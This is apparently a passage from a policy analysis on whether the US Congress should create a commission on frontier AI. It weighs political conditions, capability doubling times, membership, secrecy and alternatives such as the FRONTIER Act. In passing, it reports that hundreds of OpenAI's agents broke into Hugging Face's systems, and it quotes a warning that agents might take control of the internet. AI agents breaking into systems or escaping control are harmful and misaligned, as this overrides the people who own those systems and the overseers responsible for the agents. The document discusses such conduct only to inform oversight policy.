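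### Which conditions for influence are met?

| Condition | Met in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Crisis pressure | Mostly |
| A willing executive | No |
| Agreement on the goal | On testing and incident reports, but not on slowing AI down |
| A narrow question | Not in the current proposals |
| Credible members | Probably achievable |
| Access to company information | Only with subpoena power, and perhaps not even then |
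| A champion | Several in Congress, none in the White House |

Public pressure is much stronger than it was when Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018. In September a researcher leaving Anthropic warned that AI companies were building systems they wouldn't be able to control. Senators also began asking about an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes a burst of proposals from both parties within days of the warning. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

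That figure probably overstates concern about frontier models. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, and people can object to a data centre because of their electricity bills without worrying about losing control of AI. After September 11, nearly everyone wanted to prevent another attack. The pressure over AI, by contrast, combines worries about jobs, energy, children, chip sales to China and human extinction, and no single reform would address all of them.

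The most important missing condition is a willing executive. Trump has said the government can deal with bad uses of AI through the existing courts. In September he and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a safety accord that he called "morally binding", but its commitments are voluntary. His administration's March list of requests to Congress covers children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education, but not frontier safety.

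His position isn't completely fixed. He has said he favours "kill switches" for dangerous systems, and in June his administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. So he will accept some government control over AI models, as long as he can exercise it case by case. A commission would ask him to accept permanent rules that someone else might enforce.

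To change the law without the president's support, a commission would have to win over many Republicans in Congress. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that usually end debate. To override a veto with every member voting, it would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. A report signed by prominent Republicans might well persuade four senators. Persuading 42 Republican legislators to vote against their own president would be far harder, though the report could make a veto more embarrassing.

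Congress would face the same problem in creating the commission, because that also takes a law. President Bush resisted the 9/11 Commission until victims' families pressured him into accepting it, and nobody has their moral authority on AI. Legislators could instead put the commission in the annual defence bill, which Congress passed over Trump's veto at the end of his first term.

Members of Congress agree on some means of oversight but not on its purpose. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two possible coalitions. Progressive Democrats and populist Republicans want to curb big technology companies and slow AI down. More pragmatic members of both parties want to speed up AI adoption and keep the American lead. A commission with equal numbers from each party could still leave out one of these coalitions, so party balance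 alone wouldn't make it representative.

In the bargaining example, the parties preferred any of the three plans to deadlock, but that isn't true of every group in the AI debate. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently, and might reject a plan for testing it if he thought the plan made superintelligence look acceptable. People who want faster development may be happy with no law at all.

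The two sides are closer on specific rules. Senator Maria Cantwell's plan, Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act, a House bill for large developers, all include independent checks on frontier models. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that Cantwell also wants audits before a model's release and mandatory reports of serious incidents. Anthropic would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining disputes are about who can stop a model, how serious the danger must be, and whether federal rules should replace stricter state ones. A focal point could help with questions like these.

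None of the current proposals is narrow. Baird's four questions cover domestic regulation, enforcement, intelligence sharing and diplomacy with China, which would be a lot for a six-month report. A commission would have a better chance with a narrower question, such as "Who should test frontier models, and what should happen if one fails?" Members could answer that with a handful of main recommendations affecting a few companies and one or two agencies. They would have to leave out jobs, copyright and children's safety, the subjects many voters care about most.

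Finding credible members looks easier. Raimondo and Paul Ryan already lead the privately hosted Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce, so prominent people from both parties are willing to do this sort of work together. The parties' positions are also less settled on AI than on taxes. In November, House Democrats and Republicans started an informal AI safety and innovation caucus, which more than two dozen members have joined. A commission might therefore be able to include a few serving legislators without splitting as Obama's fiscal commission did, though the risk of a split will grow as the 2028 election approaches.

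The 9/11 Commission's hardest fights were over government documents. A commission on frontier AI would mainly need documents from companies, such as unpublished test results, incident records and evidence of how much research their models already do. Nat Purser, who works on policy at an institute that supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that models get harder to oversee as they become more powerful. Companies have a reason to withhold the most worrying evidence, and a privately hosted commission couldn't make them hand it over.

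The Warner-Rounds bill would let its commission subpoena witnesses and records, and would apply the law on contempt of Congress to anyone who refused. But federal prosecutors decide whether to bring a contempt case, and they work for an administration friendly to the industry. A company might decide that it could safely refuse, or delay until the commission closed. Subpoenas also produce only documents that already exist, and someone has to test a model to find out what it can do.

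Cantwell is the most useful potential champion. The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) lists her as the expected chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, where she could decide which bills reach a vote. Warner and Rounds have already shown they like commissions. In the House, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have worked together for months on rules for developers. But most of these people already have their own plans and may see a commission as a delay.

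### How much would AI change while a panel worked?

The usual objection to a commission on AI is that its report would be out of date by the time it appeared. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI capabilities are doubling every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. Researchers usually measure this kind of growth by how long a person would need to do the tasks that a model can complete.

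If *t* is the panel's working time and *d* is the doubling time, capability on this measure grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) while the panel works. The table applies this formula to four lengths of time. The first is an example of how quickly officials could complete a review.

| Panel | Time to report | Doublings at 7 months each | Growth | Doublings at 5 months each | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
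| Quick review by officials | 120 days | 0.6 | 1.5 times | 0.8 | 1.7 times |
| Baird's commission, first report | 6 months | 0.9 | 1.8 times | 1.2 | 2.3 times |
| Warner-Rounds commission, final report | 13 months | 1.9 | 3.6 times | 2.6 | 6.1 times |
| 9/11 Commission | About 20 months | 2.9 | 7.2 times | 4.0 | 16 times |

Suppose that when a commission starts, the best model can just manage software tasks that take a person eight hours. If that length doubles every seven months, the best model 13 months later could manage tasks of about 29 hours. The members would have spent their first hearings on systems no longer in use.

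Congress also takes time to act after a commission reports. The main law based on the 9/11 Commission's work came almost 25 months after the law that created the commission, long enough for about three and a half doublings. If Congress passed the Warner-Rounds bill at the end of January 2027, the final report would be due at the end of February 2028, in the middle of the presidential primaries. Baird hoped that a commission would make the new Congress ready to act by spring, but if Congress created her commission at the end of January, the first report would arrive at the end of July.

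These calculations are only a rough guide, because longer tasks don't translate directly into greater danger and the trend could change. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, the full report behind Fist and Khan's recommendations, finds evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research but much less certainty about how far this would speed up AI. If automation does speed up AI, the table understates the problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that a group of AI agents might be able to take control of the whole internet within six to 12 months. If he is right, even Baird's commission might be too late to prevent it.

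A commission can make recommendations that don't depend on what the latest model can do. A rule for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations may soon cover too many models or miss dangerous ones, but a law that sets out who can inspect a developer, who can order it to stop and who can change the threshold should last longer. The United States, for example, still has a director of national intelligence more than two decades after the 9/11 Commission proposed one, although al-Qaeda and the technology of spying have changed enormously.

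Even so, a commission could design the wrong institution. A law that required tests only before a model's release would miss a dangerous model that a company used internally to build its next one. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan has been reworking the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits of this kind of AI research. A commission that concentrated on public releases because they were the problem when it started could miss a more important problem that emerged before it finished.

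Interim reports would help, as they did for the National Security Commission on AI, but only if they contained something Congress could pass. The Warner-Rounds commission's interim report would contain forecasts and a guide to free learning resources, but no recommendations on legislation, which members would save for the end. A commission on frontier AI could instead propose incident reporting and access for independent testers in its first few months, and leave harder questions, such as who can halt a model, for later.

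Some campaigners would slow AI development rather than have the panel work faster. Phil Aroneanu, whose group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. But Congress would need to pass a law to impose the pause, and there is much less agreement on a pause than on testing.

### Who should sit on it?

Tama found that commissioners' political credibility predicted adoption of their recommendations better than their expertise did. This may not apply to AI. Members who don't understand how developers test models might propose audits that are easy to pass. California's working group of experts also got much of its advice into law.

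But a governor with a friendly legislature had appointed that group. The current disputes in Congress are largely about who should have power over AI, and a computer scientist's opinion on federal and state authority won't change many votes. A commission could have well-known politicians as members, a strong technical staff, and a group of specialists who check every proposal before the members vote. This works only if the members listen to the experts, and some of the Iraq Study Group's experts complained that its members hadn't listened to them.

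Baird's plan to include AI developers as members is harder to defend. Developers would know things that other members don't, but they would be voting on rules for their own companies or competitors. The National Security Commission on AI faced complaints about conflicts of interest even though it wasn't considering limits on companies. Developers could give evidence, answer written questions and comment on drafts without voting.

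The Warner-Rounds bill goes to the other extreme by forbidding leaders to appoint anyone with "any personal or financial interest" in the commission's duties. Read strictly, that might exclude anyone who owns shares in an AI company, which could rule out many people who understand the subject. Yet the bill lets the commission accept gifts of services and property, though not money, from outside the government. It seems an AI company could donate the commission's computing power even though its employees couldn't be members. A better rule would bar current employees and large shareholders of AI companies, require members' interests to be published, and prohibit gifts from companies that the recommendations would affect.

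Legislators have conflicts of interest too. Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* reports that after the election, more than 50 advocacy groups asked Schumer and Jeffries not to give important committees to allies of the industry. The groups want chairs to refuse money from political committees that technology companies support. One argument for a commission over a congressional committee is that a retired politician who will never run again doesn't need those donations.

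A commission would need some secrecy, both to help its members bargain and to protect security. A public hearing on how a model helped someone find a weakness in a power grid could help the next attacker. The Warner-Rounds bill would exempt its commission from both the Federal Advisory Committee Act and the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets people request government records. The members could then meet in private, but nobody could sue to get their ethics forms, as EPIC did with the National Security Commission. Because many people already suspect that AI companies write their own rules, a commission would do better to publish those forms voluntarily, hold most hearings in public, and keep private only its deliberations and the technical evidence that attackers could use.

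### Would it become an excuse for delay?

A company or a president who opposes regulation can ask Congress to wait for the commission, and there is some reason to worry about this. Earlier congressional working groups and committees on AI produced outlines and road maps but no law on frontier models. In California, Newsom's working group coincided with a year's delay and a weaker bill, although the alternative may have been no bill at all.

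Congress has more to lose by waiting for a commission now than it did two years ago. Bills already exist, the Democrats have new majorities, and public interest could fade before the commission reports. Supporters could win a vote in spring 2027, and a commission would not be worth giving that up.

Congress can reduce the danger of delay by passing the easiest measures in the same law that creates the commission. Incident reporting is a good candidate because it appears in several rival plans and would give the commission evidence. Congress could also set a date for a committee vote on the commission's draft bill. The date wouldn't bind a future majority, but missing it would be visible. If opponents accepted the commission but refused every interim measure, that would be good evidence that they mainly wanted the delay.

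A commission that failed to persuade Trump could still prepare a plan for someone else to use. The Hart-Rudman Commission's proposal for a homeland security agency became more useful after a disaster, and the Iraq Study Group's plan became more useful when a new candidate arrived. A report on frontier AI published in early 2028 would reach every presidential campaign, and commission members could brief both parties' candidates, which they couldn't do if they worked for the White House.

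Preparation may also prevent a bad law. The Institute for Progress worries that a public backlash could lead to poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. After a serious AI accident, Congress would probably act within weeks, and it would use whatever plan was available. Having a considered plan ready seems worth $5 million, even with only a modest chance that anyone uses it.

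The draft bill would need updating, though, because the roughly 25 months from December 2026 to the next president's inauguration in January 2029 allow for more than three and a half doublings at the seven-month rate. A small staff would have to keep the bill current after the members left. The Solarium Commission's successor project does this for cybersecurity, and a foundation could pay for something similar.

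### How does it compare with the alternatives?

| Option | Who is in charge | Power over AI companies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional commission | Members whom both parties' leaders choose | Subpoenas, if the law grants them | Needs a law to exist and another to have any effect |
| Joint select committee | Legislators from both chambers | Subpoenas | Party pressure and jealous committee chairs |
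| Super Intelligence Force | Four administration officials | Whatever their agencies already have | No independence from the president |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress, then the agencies that enforce it | Binding duties for large developers | Needs 60 senators and the president's signature |
| Standing evaluator | Professional staff | Testing, compulsory only if a law says so | Depends on its department and its budget |

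A joint select committee has a large practical advantage over a commission. The House and Senate can create it by a resolution that doesn't go to the president, so Trump couldn't veto it. Its members could also introduce its bill themselves. But they would still be sitting politicians who had to answer to their own parties. In 2011 Congress asked a joint select committee of six Democrats and six Republicans for a plan to cut the deficit. The committee didn't produce one, even though Congress had promised a quick vote on its plan and threatened automatic spending cuts if it failed.

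Existing committees can also do part of the work. Their Democratic chairs can issue subpoenas from January, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects dozens of promises to investigate technology companies. Those investigations could uncover facts sooner than a commission that still has to hire staff. But Republicans will have less reason to trust the findings, especially when the target is the Trump administration.

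Trump's task force has the opposite strengths. Its members run agencies, can see classified information and have access to the president, so he could order changes the day they proposed them. The president's support usually gives an executive panel a good chance of influence, but here it comes with a limit on what the members can usefully recommend. They can improve coordination between agencies, and perhaps persuade Trump to order more testing. A Democratic Congress is unlikely to accept their word that no law is necessary.

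The FRONTIER Act would do the most if it passed. Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced it on July 23 with Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Frontier developers would have to manage catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, and the largest would face stricter requirements. A commission could add little by drafting another bill on the same topics.

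A commission might help if the sponsors can't agree. The original bill would set uniform national standards, but Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are less strict. Obernolte hasn't accepted her changes, and she may go ahead without him. A respected outside panel could offer a compromise, such as overriding state laws for a few years and only for developers that pass federal audits. A handful of legislators meeting in private could also offer one, as a small group did for Social Security in 1983, and they could do it in weeks. Congress should probably try private talks before it creates a commission.

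None of these bodies can test every new model, which requires a permanent evaluator. The United States already has a small one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, but FedScoop points out that Congress has never formally authorised it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed its name and purpose in 2025, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, and a secretary could presumably also close it. Baird says its parent agency develops standards by consensus and isn't a regulator.

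The department's other work raises doubts about the centre's independence. The Commerce Department licenses exports of AI chips but also has commercial reasons to encourage them. Lau and colleagues describe a press report that its agents had spent months investigating a major Nvidia customer for suspected smuggling when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then moved to the Justice Department. House Democrats are investigating whether investments linked to Lutnick's family affected his decisions. The department says it followed proper procedure, and the testing centre had no reported part in the case. Still, an evaluator whose findings could cost a company billions of dollars needs protection from superiors who might want different findings.

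Congress could start by writing the centre into law, as the draft Great American AI Act would do, though the draft would leave the centre's guidelines voluntary. It could go further by giving the centre's director a fixed term, guaranteeing the centre access to models before release, and requiring it to send its results to both parties' leaders on the relevant committees. Trump's dismissal of the National Science Board shows that a statute may not be enough, but sending the results to Congress would at least make it harder for an administration to withhold them.

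### Would it suit other countries?

The case for a commission depends partly on features of American government that many countries don't share, such as the need for 60 Senate votes to pass most laws. A British prime minister with a secure majority in the House of Commons can pass a law on AI without the opposition's votes, but might still want a bipartisan commission so that the next government keeps the law. Britain also has a standing evaluator, the AI Security Institute, which ministers founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The more pressing question for Britain is what legal powers, if any, the institute should have. A short inquiry to which ministers had a duty to reply could help answer it, but ministers who already know what they want would lose time by appointing one.

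The European Union has already passed binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models, so a commission on whether to regulate them would come too late, but one could review how well the rules work. In countries such as Sweden, where committees of inquiry are a normal part of lawmaking, a temporary panel on AI would need less political justification than in the United States. However, the doubling times would be the same, and consultation would take three months in addition to the inquiry.

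A smaller country has less control over frontier developers, because most of them are American or Chinese. Its panel might concentrate on which foreign test results to trust, how its own agencies should use AI and what to do in an emergency. International agreements depend on governments continuing to talk after a panel has closed. Cantwell has proposed a secure channel to China for AI emergencies, like the Cold War line to Moscow, and governments would have to keep it staffed.

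### Which tasks suit a temporary panel?

A temporary commission suits decisions that Congress needs to make once and then leave alone for some years. It could propose how to divide authority between Washington and the states, which official can order a developer to stop, what evidence that official needs, and how to protect an evaluator from political interference. These questions are hard because people disagree about who should hold power, and a plan signed by prominent members of both parties would give legislators some political cover.

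A commission would also be well suited to investigating a single major incident. Its members could establish what happened before they argued about remedies, as the 9/11 Commission did. A break-in by hundreds of AI agents would be a suitable subject if the commission could get the company's records and hire people who understood them. If such incidents became frequent, the government would need permanent investigators, like those it has for plane crashes.

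Testing models, receiving incident reports, checking auditors and updating technical thresholds all need a permanent body, because the work starts again with every new model. A commission can recommend how to set up that body but can't replace it. Congress shouldn't wait for the commission's final report before giving the existing centre a legal basis and enough money to keep testing.
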